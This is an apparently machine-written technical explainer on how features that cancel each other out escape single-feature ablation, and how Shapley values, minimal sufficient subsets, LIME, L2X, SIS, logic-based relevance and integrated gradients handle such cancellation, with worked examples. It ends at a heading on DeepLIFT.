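# Features that cancel each other out: what single-feature ablation misses, and how attribution methods and their tests cope

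## What a cancelling group is, and why removing one feature at a time misses it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. These parts, called features, can be the words of a review, patches of an image, or the columns of a patient record. A high score means the feature contributed a lot to the prediction, and a score near zero means it contributed little or nothing. Developers use these scores to check whether a classifier that separates wolves from huskies relies on the animal or on the background. A person refused a loan may want to know which entry on the form counted against them.

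One simple way to score a feature is to remove it and run the model again. Suppose a program that rates reviews gives 0.9 to a text containing the word "good" and 0.2 to the same text without it. The word's score is then 0.7. A word can score zero even if the program uses it, because features can offset each other. Praise and complaint in the same review may balance exactly, and if each side has one more word than it needs for its full effect, deleting any single word leaves the rating unchanged. The test then gives every word a score of zero, although the rating depends on the words as a group.

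### Baselines and subset values

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A credit model with twelve columns needs twelve numbers, so removing the income column means replacing its value with another. The replacement is called the baseline. It can be a zero, an average, a black patch in an image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Many text models accept inputs of any length, so one can also delete a word from their input. Ablation means replacing or deleting a feature and then running the model again.

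Much of the field relies on removing one feature at a time. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods by how they remove features, which model output they examine, and how they summarize the results for a person to read. For that last step, six of the methods remove each feature individually. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and checks how the prediction changes. A permutation test shuffles one column across the whole dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new model without the column.

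Let N be the set of all features and S any subset of it. To study features in groups, we define the subset value v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are present. So v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output on the baseline alone, with no features present.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common ways to compute v(S). The first replaces the missing features with fixed baseline values. The second averages the output over values of the missing features drawn from the data, regardless of the remaining features. The third averages only over values that are plausible given the remaining features, which keeps the altered inputs realistic but requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. The two averages agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

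This choice can decide whether a feature appears to matter. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a study of what a zero importance score means, gives the example of two columns that always hold the same number and a model that averages them, f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. For the input (2, 2), the output is 2. Replacing the first column with a baseline of 0 lowers the output to 1, so the column's effect is 1. Averaging over plausible values leaves the output at 2, because the first column can only be 2 when the second is 2, so the effect is 0. Both answers are correct, since the model's formula uses the first column even though that column adds no information beyond the second. The worked examples that follow use a fixed baseline, or plain deletion for words.

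### Single-feature effects and cancelling groups

The single-feature effect of feature i is the difference that its removal makes when every other feature stays in place:

Δᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

Here N∖{i} is the set of all features except i. A feature with Δᵢ = 0 is only individually irrelevant, because Δᵢ compares the model's output on just two inputs and leaves every other combination of features untested. Raskutti and colleagues reserve a much stronger term, the global functional null, for a feature the model does not depend on anywhere.

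A cancelling group is a set of features G that meets two conditions:

- v(N∖G) = v(N), so removing all of G together leaves the prediction unchanged;
- v(N∖H) ≠ v(N) for at least one smaller set H inside G, so removing some part of G does change it.

The second condition excludes sets of features that the model ignores, which would pass the first. Under both conditions, if removing H changes the output by some amount d, removing the rest of G afterwards must change it by −d to return it to its original value. If the model ignores the word "the", adding it to a cancelling group gives a larger cancelling group, so in practice the smallest groups are the interesting ones. Real networks rarely give exactly the same number for two different inputs, so a change should count only if it exceeds some threshold.

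*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that scores beer reviews. The model adds up a score for each opinion, including +1 for "amazing", +0.6 for "good" and −0.6 for "bad", and clips the total to the range from −1 to 1. A review that says only that the smell is good and the taste is bad gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Removing both opinion words leaves the score at 0, while removing only "good" gives −0.6 and removing only "bad" gives +0.6. The two words form a cancelling group, but in this simple case removing one word at a time still recovers the size and sign of each word's score.

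The same is true of any model that adds one contribution per feature. In such a model Δᵢ is the contribution of feature i, so if every Δᵢ in a group is zero, removing any part of the group leaves the output unchanged. A cancelling pair shows up under single removal in any model, because the only smaller sets to remove are its two members, one at a time. Single removal can therefore miss a cancelling group only if the group has at least three features and the model combines them by something other than addition.

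### The four-word rule

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives a rule that meets both requirements. Either of the words "amazing" and "awesome" cancels out with either of the words "horrible" and "awful". One way to write it as a model is

v(S) = OR(amazing, awesome) − OR(horrible, awful)

where OR equals 1 if at least one of its two words is in S, and 0 otherwise. One word of praise earns the full +1 and a second adds nothing; complaints work the same way with the opposite sign. Take a text that contains all four words. Four words have sixteen subsets, and these are their values:

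| Words removed | Words left | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0 |
| any single word (4 ways) | the other three | 0 |
| one of praise and one of complaint (4 ways) | one of each | 0 |
| "amazing" and "awesome" | "horrible" and "awful" | −1 |
| "horrible" and "awful" | "amazing" and "awesome" | +1 |
| both words of praise and one of complaint (2 ways) | one word of complaint | −1 |
| both words of complaint and one of praise (2 ways) | one word of praise | +1 |
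| all four | none | 0 |

Deleting any one of the four words doesn't change the output. Without "amazing", "awesome" still supplies the +1, and without "awful", "horrible" still supplies the −1. Deleting all four words together also has no effect, because the praise and the complaint disappear together. Of the fifteen possible deletions, only six change the output, and each of these deletes both words on one side and leaves at least one on the other.

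Redundancy within each side hides the words' effects when they are removed one at a time, and cancellation between the sides hides them when the whole group is removed. Testing each word and then the whole group therefore gives the same results as it would for four unused words.

Three features are enough to hide a cancellation. Suppose a model returns −1 for a text that contains "horrible" and no praise, and 0 for everything else. For a text with "horrible", "amazing" and "awesome", it returns 0. Removing any one of these words leaves the output at 0, and so does removing all three, but removing both "amazing" and "awesome" changes it to −1.

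Camburu uses the four words as a counterexample to her own check, which applies to a model that selects some of the words in a review and predicts from those alone. Suppose the model gives its original prediction when run on only the selected words. If deleting a single unselected word from the full review changes the prediction, other unselected words must have been offsetting it. In the notation above, the unselected words are G and the deleted word is H. A change proves that a cancelling group exists, but the absence of a change doesn't rule one out, because the unselected words might follow something like the four-word rule.

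In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) had already raised the problem. They tested words for relevance by removing them one at a time, and warned that a word with no effect of its own "may be essential in combination with other tokens". The thesis and the 2020 paper then treated feature cancellations as a problem in their own right, and distinguished those that occur in the model on the complete input from those that arise only because removing words alters the text. The thesis leaves open whether anyone can check for unselected features that cancel each other without a number of model runs that grows exponentially. Removing each word of a 20-word review in turn takes 20 runs beyond the original one. Trying every subset takes about a million, and a review of 145 words, the average length in one of the thesis's datasets, has more than 10⁴³ subsets.

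### Other reasons for a zero

Cancellation is one of several reasons why an ablation may leave the output where it was, and each calls for a different second look.

| Why the output does not change | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the feature | "the" in the four-word rule | Nothing; no removal from any subset has an effect |
| Another feature does the same job | "amazing" beside "awesome", with no complaint in the text | Removing both words: the output falls from 1 to 0 |
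| Redundant features offset other features | All four words of the four-word rule | Removing one side completely |
| The output has reached a limit | "bad" in a review whose total would otherwise exceed 1 | The total before clipping |
| The feature needs a partner that is absent | "very" in a model that reacts only to "very good" | Adding the partner |
| The feature already has its baseline value | An income equal to the average income used as baseline | Another baseline |
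| The effect is smaller than the threshold | Ten words worth 0.05 each, with a threshold of 0.1 | Removing several of them together |

Redundancy is the cause that people most easily confuse with cancellation, but removing the features together distinguishes the two. If two features do the same job and nothing offsets them, removing both changes the output, so they fail the first condition for a cancelling group. The redundancy may also be in the data, even if the model contains no OR. *LUCID* (2026), an attribution method that replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the others, gives the example of a model that uses both temperature and season. Each largely determines the other, so plausible replacements stay close to the original and both scores are small. These small scores reflect how little each feature adds to the other and do not show whether the pair matters. *LUCID*'s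 remedy is to replace both features together and compare the group score with the individual scores.

Features that act only together are another case. Suppose the output is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either or both gives 0, so single removal finds each feature and joint removal confirms the pair. Adding one feature at a time to an empty input misses the pair, because the output stays at 0. Raskutti and colleagues use a related case, in which the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, but once one coin is known, the other determines it. If this rule is treated as a model, with two heads as the input and tails as the baseline, the coins form a cancelling group, because the output is 0 with both heads or none and 1 with either alone. Since the group is a pair, removing one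 head leaves the other alone and changes the output, so single removal detects it.

When a model clips its output to a fixed range, removing one of two cancelling features can change the score while removing the other does not. The beer review in the 2020 paper by Camburu and colleagues has an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, for a total of 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. Deleting "good" lowers the score to 0.4. Deleting "bad" raises the total to 1.6, which the model clips back to 1, so "bad" appears to have no influence. Classifiers do something similar when they convert an internal score into a probability. With the usual logistic curve, scores of 12 and 9 both give a probability above 0.999, so removing a feature worth 3 points can change the probability by only about 0.0001. Measuring the score before it is clipped or converted avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with the four-word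 rule, where the output is in the middle of its range.

Testing each feature by adding it to an otherwise empty input supplements single removal and takes little extra computation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) builds a method on comparing the two tests. For each feature, the method computes the in-context effect, the single-feature effect averaged over a set of background examples, and the standalone effect, the change from adding the feature to a background example. It labels a feature with neither effect "inactive". It labels the others "standalone", "amplified", "redundant", "gated" or "reversed", depending on how the presence of the other features changes the effect.

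Applied to the four-word rule, with the empty text as the only background, the comparison detects that "amazing" matters but gives it a misleading label. The word has an in-context effect of 0 and a standalone effect of 1, so it isn't labelled "inactive". Oh calls a feature redundant only if the remaining features by themselves reproduce at least half of the lost effect. Here the remaining words, "awesome", "horrible" and "awful", together give 0, because the complaint offsets the praise. "Amazing" is therefore labelled "gated", which means that the other features weaken or switch off its effect without replacing it, even though "awesome" could fully replace it. This happens because the method treats all the other features as one block, so it misses effects that cancel within the block. The method otherwise works well. On fitted models in Oh's experiments, its labels agreed with the logic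 behind the data in 95% of cases.

A test that looks only for individually relevant words can find none in most of its inputs, as an experiment in Camburu's thesis shows. The trained network in the experiment predicts beer ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for appearance, aroma and palate, using only words that it selects from each review. Camburu kept only the reviews in which the network, given just its selected words, selected all of them again. In 73.2% of these reviews for appearance, 66.5% for palate and 58.0% for aroma, removing any single selected word changed the prediction by less than 0.1. These percentages do not measure how often features cancel, because Camburu considers the threshold strict, some reviews may have had ratings close to the network's default, and plain redundancy would produce the same result.

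### Models that cannot contain a cancelling group

Some subset values rule out cancelling groups altogether. Suppose that adding a feature never lowers the output, whichever features are already there. Mathematicians call such a function monotone. Take any group G and any smaller set H inside it. Removing G leaves the fewest features, removing H leaves more, and N contains them all, so

v(N∖G) ≤ v(N∖H) ≤ v(N)

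If the two ends are equal, the value in the middle must equal them too, so a group that meets the first condition of the definition cannot meet the second. The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies to an output that never rises as features are added. It also holds with a tolerance: if the ends differ by less than 0.1, the middle differs from either end by less than 0.1. In either kind of model, if removing a whole group leaves the output unchanged, removing any part of it would too. This inference fails under the four-word rule.

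Whether features form a cancelling group depends on v, and so on the input and the baseline as well as the model. Even a model that increases with every column can produce a cancelling group. Let f = x₁ + x₂, with the input (3, 1) and the baseline (2, 2). The prediction is 4. Removing the first column gives 3, removing the second gives 5, and removing both gives 4 again. The effects offset each other because the first value is above its baseline and the second is below.

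Raskutti and colleagues consider the lowest error that any model of a given type could reach when retrained on a given set of columns. Adding columns can never raise this error, because the model can ignore them, so the measure is monotone. With unlimited data, cancelling groups therefore do not exist under this measure. LOCO estimates it for one column at a time, so it can help show whether a prediction task needs a column. It cannot show how a particular trained model produced a particular output, which is where features cancel.

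Large trained systems do not seem to be monotone when engineers perturb their features. *FORTE* (2026), a framework for deciding which features an industrial recommender system can drop, perturbs feature groups jointly because groups that passed individual tests turned out to matter in the joint test. It perturbs 189 groups cumulatively, in 20 random orders, and averages how much each group adds to the loss of ranking accuracy. Some contributions are negative. One group that the model uses in two places scored +0.080% in one and −0.050% in the other, and fewer than a third of the candidates had a positive contribution in every order. With effects this small, part of the variation may be measurement noise. The figures also concern accuracy over a whole dataset, where cancellation between features is mixed with redundancy, so they do not identify a cancelling group in any single recommendation.

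## What Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets report

Removing one feature at a time uses only two subset values for each feature, v(N) and v(N∖{i}). Two popular kinds of explanation, Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, use more. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all subsets of the other features. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that gives the original prediction on its own and includes no unnecessary features. The two can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong, and the disagreement is clear when features cancel.

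### The two definitions

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a gain among players who had earned it together. In a model, the features are the players, and the gain is the difference between the prediction and the output on the baseline. With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. To see where the weights come from, start with the baseline input and add the features one at a time in a random order. The weight of S is the chance that exactly the features in S arrive before i, so φᵢ is the average change in output when i arrives. Within any one order the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too.

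Camburu's thesis recounts the argument that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed in 2017 that they are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up as above, a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature that contributes at least as much to every subset in one model as in another gets at least as high a score in the first. An exact calculation needs the values of all 2ⁿ subsets, so Lundberg and Lee's software, SHAP, approximates the scores.

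A minimal sufficient subset M meets two conditions:

- v(M) = v(N), so M alone gives the original prediction;
- v(M′) ≠ v(N) for every smaller set M′ inside M.

Without the second condition, the whole input would always qualify. One prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets. In practice, "equal" means equal within some tolerance.

If G is a cancelling group, then v(N∖G) = v(N), so the features outside G are sufficient. Some minimal sufficient subset therefore lies entirely outside G, and an explainer that returns only one subset may leave out the whole group.

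### An average over altered inputs, or the features used on this one

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a small rule-based model of film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good". If not, it returns 0.7 for "nice", then 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. Its minimal sufficient subset is "nice" alone, but the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Good" gets 0.3 because it raises the output from 0 to 0.6 in the half of the orders where it is added before "nice", and adds nothing in the rest.

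The model scores a second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", at 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is now "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" gets about three times the value of "very", even though on the complete text the model stops at "very good" without checking for "nice".

Camburu calls Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation, because they average the model's behaviour over altered versions of the input. She calls a minimal sufficient subset a pointwise explanation, because it lists the features that the model used on this input. On her account, both are true of the model, and which one to prefer depends on what the user wants to know. The word "pointwise" is a little loose, though, because testing whether "nice" is sufficient still means running the model on an altered input, with the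 other words deleted.

There is little evidence about which kind of explanation people find more natural. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide credit for a payment equal to the highest of three scores, 5, 4 and 0. They report that everyone answered 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that the paper doesn't give the number of participants or their instructions. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the attribution method integrated gradients, considered the minimum of two numbers, 1 and 3. Their method gives all the credit to the 1, whereas Shapley values split it equally. They regarded the choice between these results as subjective.

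### The beer review

Camburu and colleagues apply both kinds of explanation to the review with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". Under their model's full rules, each opinion word attaches to the nearest aspect word still in the text. When several opinions attach to one aspect, the model counts only the strongest if they have the same sign and adds them if their signs differ. It then sums the results over the aspects and clips the total, which gives 1 for this review.

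The second column below shows the paper's Shapley values. They don't exactly match the values in the third column, which follow from the printed rules, but the ranking and signs agree. The remaining columns also follow from the printed rules.

| Word | Shapley value, as published | Shapley value, from the rules | Output without the word | Minimal sufficient subsets that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
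| amazing | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0 | all three |
| good | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.4 | none |
| bad | −0.23 | −0.30 | 1 | none |
| smell | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | one |
| appearance | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.4 | one |
| taste | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | one |

Deleting "smell" lowers the score to 0.4, as deleting "good" does, but for a different reason. "Good" then attaches to "appearance", where the stronger "amazing" overrides it. Deleting "taste" leaves the score at 1, as deleting "bad" does, but without clipping. "Bad" then attaches to "smell" and cancels "good" there.

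Camburu and colleagues report a single minimal sufficient subset, {amazing, appearance}. Under the printed rules, {amazing, smell} and {amazing, taste} also score 1, because "amazing" attaches to whichever aspect word is left. No set without "amazing" scores above 0.6, so there are no other minimal sufficient subsets. The {amazing, smell} and {amazing, taste} subsets are by-products of deletion, since the reviewer called neither the smell nor the taste amazing. An explainer that returned {amazing, taste} would meet both conditions but badly mislead its reader.

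None of the three subsets contains "good" or "bad". A reader who sees only {amazing, appearance} would conclude that the model ignored the smell and the taste, although it scored both and the scores offset each other. The Shapley values show that "good" and "bad" had opposite effects, but not that the effects are equal in size. In the published figures, "good" and "smell" add up to 0.55 and "bad" and "taste" to −0.20, so the smell seems to outweigh the taste. The values of 0.15 for "smell" and 0.03 for "taste" also suggest that the model gives more weight to smell than to taste, although it treats them alike.

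Camburu and colleagues therefore recommend reading the two explanations together. The Shapley values show that "good" and "bad" can move the score, and the subset shows that the model reaches the same score without them. Because the two words' Shapley values have opposite signs, this points to a cancellation. In the first film review, "good" also has a sizeable Shapley value and is missing from the subset, but the reason is redundancy. A word that appears in only one explanation therefore needs a further test, which removes it together with the words suspected of offsetting it and then removes each side separately.

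Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets together reveal the cancellation in the previous section's four-word text, which removing single words misses. "Amazing" raises the output by 1 if it is added before "awesome" and has no effect if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is +½. By the same reasoning, "awesome" also gets +½ and each word of complaint gets −½. The minimal sufficient subset is empty, because the text without any of the four words also scores 0. A complete cancellation should produce both large Shapley values of opposite signs and an empty subset.

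### When both explanations come out empty

The function XNOR returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 with neither feature present, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. Adding the first feature therefore lowers the output by 1, and adding the second raises it by 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values are ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. The minimal sufficient subset is empty because the baseline already gives the prediction. A model that always returned 1 would have the same Shapley values and minimal sufficient subset, even though removing either feature from XNOR flips its output.

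In this example single removal detects the dependence and the Shapley values miss it, while the reverse is true in the four-word example. Combining the two examples gives a model whose dependence all three tests miss. The model returns 1 if OR(a, b) equals OR(c, d) and 0 otherwise, and all four features are present. Removing any one feature changes nothing, because its partner keeps the OR at 1. The empty input also gives 1, so the minimal sufficient subset is empty. By symmetry the four Shapley values are equal, and since they add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 0, each is 0. But removing a and b together changes the output to 0.

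The zeros for XNOR depend on the baseline. Suppose a missing feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v(S) is the average output. Then v(∅) = ½. Knowing one feature leaves the average at ½, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each feature contributes nothing when added first and ½ when added second, so both Shapley values are ¼. This baseline removes the zeros for XNOR, but not for every function.

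### What LIME, L2X and SIS would return

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives neighbourhood explanations. In the form Camburu describes, it runs the model on all combinations of kept and removed features and fits a linear regression to the outputs. For the four words, a regression that weights all sixteen subsets equally gives +½ and −½, the same as the Shapley values. For XNOR, it gives 0 to both features and predicts ½ for an input on which the model returns 1. Camburu notes that LIME can fail in this way because its regression need not reproduce the prediction it explains. For the beer review, weighting the 64 subsets equally gives 0.71 for "amazing", 0.36 for "good" and −0.43 for "bad", and the regression predicts 0.81 for the review.

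LIME usually gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. The more strongly it does this, the closer its scores come to those of single removal, so the scores of the four words shrink towards zero and those of XNOR's features become positive. With equal weights, LIME does detect the features of the model that compares OR(a, b) with OR(c, d), and gives each a score of ¼. It can do so because its scores do not have to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

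L2X (Learning to Explain) trains a selector to pick the features that carry the most information about the model's prediction, rather than scoring features. The user must fix the number of features, k, in advance for all inputs. Camburu points out that the result can therefore violate either condition for a minimal sufficient subset. On the four-word text, k = 1 cannot reproduce the score of 0, because any single word scores +1 or −1. With k = 2, the selector could choose one word from each side, which reproduces the 0 and shows the cancellation, though the empty text would have been enough. On the beer review, with k = 4, it could choose {amazing, appearance, bad, taste}, which scores only 0.4. INVASE, a related method, lets the number of features vary between inputs.

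SIS (sufficient input subsets) searches for several minimal sufficient subsets, but no two of them can share a feature. All three subsets of the beer review contain "amazing", so SIS would return only one. Camburu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model that scores only taste is given "Tastes good, refreshing". "Tastes" with either opinion word gives 0.6, but SIS would return only one of these pairs because both contain "Tastes". SIS would return no subset for the four words or for XNOR.

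A search that deletes words one by one can stop too early on such inputs. Starting from the four-word text, it can delete "amazing" and then "awful" without changing the output. It must then stop at "awesome" and "horrible", since deleting either one changes the output to −1 or +1. This pair is not minimal, because the empty set is also sufficient, but it tells a reader more about the model than the empty set does.

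### The logic-based critique

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), who work in formal logic, attack Shapley values on more general grounds in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Under their stricter definition, a set of features is sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

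An abductive explanation has to work with every replacement value for the missing features, whereas a minimal sufficient subset only has to work with one value for each. For XNOR at (1, 1), neither feature alone guarantees equality, so the only abductive explanation contains both. If each of the four words may be present or absent, one word of praise and one of complaint together guarantee a score of 0. There are four such pairs, so all four words are relevant. Cancellation cannot make this definition miss a feature, because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that sufficiency in this sense is monotone, and the previous section showed that a monotone function has no cancelling groups.

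The *Refutation* computes Shapley values with the uniform average that gave ¼ for XNOR, and still finds relevant features with a value of exactly zero. In one example with three binary features, the model returns the first feature if the third is 0 and the second if the third is 1. At (1, 1, 1) the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant, but their Shapley values are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Adding the third feature after only the first lowers the average output from ¾ to ½, while adding it after only the second raises the average from ¾ to 1. These changes have equal weight, so they cancel in the Shapley average, and adding the third feature first or last has no effect. Huang and Marques-Silva extend the construction to any odd number of features, starting at three, by using one feature to switch between two copies of the same function.

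Another of their examples shows the opposite error. The model returns 1 if the first feature is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. At (0, 0, 1), the first feature alone guarantees an output of 0, so the other two are irrelevant. But the third gets a Shapley value of 0.083, because the average includes subsets in which the first feature is unknown. In those subsets, learning that the third feature is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely.

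To measure how often this happens, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on all sixteen inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.90%, a relevant feature had a value of zero for at least one input. Relevant features had a value of zero 43,008 times across just over a million combinations of function and input, so this problem affects at most about 4% of the combinations.

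Trained models show a milder version of the problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* tested small decision trees that were trained on six public datasets with six to ten features and converted into logical circuits. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero, but irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for between 3.1% and 59.4% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. The SHAP software added further errors, and its ranking matched the ranking by exact Shapley values for only 3.53% of the inputs. A follow-up by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs. For two inputs, the patient's area of residence was relevant but had a value of zero.

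The follow-up also answers objections from defenders of Shapley values. Some say the earlier counterexamples were artificial. The researchers reply with the published tree and add that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Others object that Shapley values come in several versions, including some with a fixed baseline. The researchers respond that fixed baselines caused problems far more often in their first experiments, which fits the behaviour of XNOR. Another objection is that their definition of relevance is arbitrary, and they answer that it has been used in logic since the 1990s. They also prove that changing the prediction by altering as few features as possible never involves an irrelevant feature.

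The objection most relevant to cancelling features is that the two measures describe different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot see what a Shapley value could mean if it gives zero to a decisive feature and a large score to an irrelevant one. Under Camburu's distinction, however, the value describes average behaviour over altered inputs. In the example with the input (0, 0, 1), the third feature affects the output on other inputs, so its score of 0.083 is a correct average. This score also doesn't break the rule that a feature without influence gets zero, because in Shapley's theory "without influence" means that the feature changes no subset value. The zeros are a bigger problem, because a feature with a value of zero may still have large effects that offset each other.

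*Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies a different problem, the responsibility of individual database facts for a query result, but it helps clarify the disagreement. It explains that the Shapley formula needs a game, meaning a rule that assigns a number to every subset. A classifier does not provide one, because it cannot run with values missing. SHAP defines a game by averaging the classifier's output over the possible completions, but other games can be used with the same formula.

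### Revised scores

The critics have since adopted this approach themselves. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) bases scores on abductive explanations instead of average outputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula and changes only the subset values. In its case study, a model with a numerical output receives the input (1, 1), and the usual scores are zero for the first feature and non-zero for the second. The abductive explanations contradict both scores. With suitable new subset values, the formula becomes a case of the Shapley–Shubik index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

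One such choice is a function g(S) that equals 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature never lowers g, so the steps in the average are never negative and cannot offset each other. Every relevant feature gets a positive score and every irrelevant one gets zero. XNOR at (1, 1) now gives ½ to each feature. In the example where one feature chooses between the other two, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the third feature's score is no longer zero.

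Later work extends the approach. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares the theoretical scores with those from the software tool nuSHAP. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds scores based on the Banzhaf index, which gives all subsets the same weight. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes the usual Shapley scores as a prime example of a method that provably lacks rigour.

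Computing the new scores exactly is hard. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already argued that a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete in general for the kind of circuit used in the paper's experiments, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. For some simpler models, including decision trees, this can be decided quickly.

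The new scores also lose information about cancellation. For the four-word text, g gives every word ¼, so the scores no longer show that two words push the output up and two push it down. In the beer review, if each word may be present or deleted, the smallest set that guarantees a score of 1 is {amazing, appearance, good, smell}, and every other set that does so contains these four words. They get ¼ each, while "bad" and "taste" get zero. "Good" is in the set because without it "bad" could lower the score, but the new scores don't show that "bad" has any effect. The ordinary Shapley value of −0.23 for "bad" is more informative about this.

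## Methods that trace positive and negative effects separately

Computing Shapley values or searching for a sufficient subset requires running the model on many altered inputs. In a neural network, it is quicker to pass scores backwards from the output, layer by layer, until every input feature has one. Most methods that do this pass back a single signed number at each step, which easily hides effects that cancel. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule and a later method, CAFE, avoid some of this loss by handling positive and negative effects separately.

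### Where the cancelled effects go

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Gradient × input, one of the simplest backward methods, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. On ReLU networks, the basic form of layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), another backward method, gives the same scores.

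*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the loss with a unit of an imagined heart-attack model, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both, the input to ReLU is −0.1 and the output is 0. ReLU is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and both features score 0, although the output would be 0.9 without x₂.

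Effects can also cancel further back, where several paths lead to the same feature. The four-word rule from the first section is an example. A network can compute OR(amazing, awesome) as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 if the words are present. When both words are present, both units are active, so "amazing" gets +1 through the first and −1 through the second, for a total of 0. The same happens to the other three words, so gradient × input gives all four words a score of 0, just as removing one word at a time does.

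A zero gradient, which Raskutti and colleagues call a pointwise null, is a much weaker finding than the global functional null mentioned in the first section. They place a local null between the two, in which the function ignores a feature throughout a small region around the input. Each of the four words meets this condition, since small changes to a or b leave the output at 0.

### Integrated gradients

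Integrated gradients looks beyond the immediate surroundings of the input. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

This is enough for the four-word rule. When all four words are at strength α, each OR equals 2α up to α = ½ and then stays at 1. The gradient for "amazing" is therefore 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Each word of praise gets +½ and each complaint gets −½, the same as their Shapley values.

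But positive and negative gradients can also cancel in the average. The formula 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂ agrees with XNOR whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is −1 + 2x₂. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this gradient rises steadily from −1 to +1, so its average is 0 and x₁ scores 0. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 0. Integrating the negative and positive parts of the gradient separately would give −¼ and +¼ for each input.

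*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) divides an output into the effects of single features and the effects of features acting together. In the formula above, each feature has an effect of −1 on its own, and the pair has a joint effect of +2. Integrated gradients gives each feature its own −1 plus half of the +2, so each feature again gets 0.

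Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a faithful method. A feature's own effect should go entirely to that feature, a joint effect should go only to the features that take part in it, and those features should receive all of it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three. The zeros for XNOR therefore break none of these principles. The principles cover how a method distributes the effects, and the cancellation occurs afterwards, when the method adds up each feature's shares.

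### DeepLIFT and the RevealCancel rule

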